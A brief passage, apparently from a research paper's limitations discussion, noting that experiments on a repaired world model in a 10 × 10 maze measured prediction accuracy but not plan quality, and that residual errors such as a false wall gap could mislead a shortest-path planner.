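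The experiments measured prediction accuracy and disagreement between models, but did not test whether planners then chose better plans. In the 10 × 10 maze, the repaired model still mispredicted 2.8 per cent of events. If one of those errors is a false gap in a wall, a planner looking for the shortest route may still plan a path through it.
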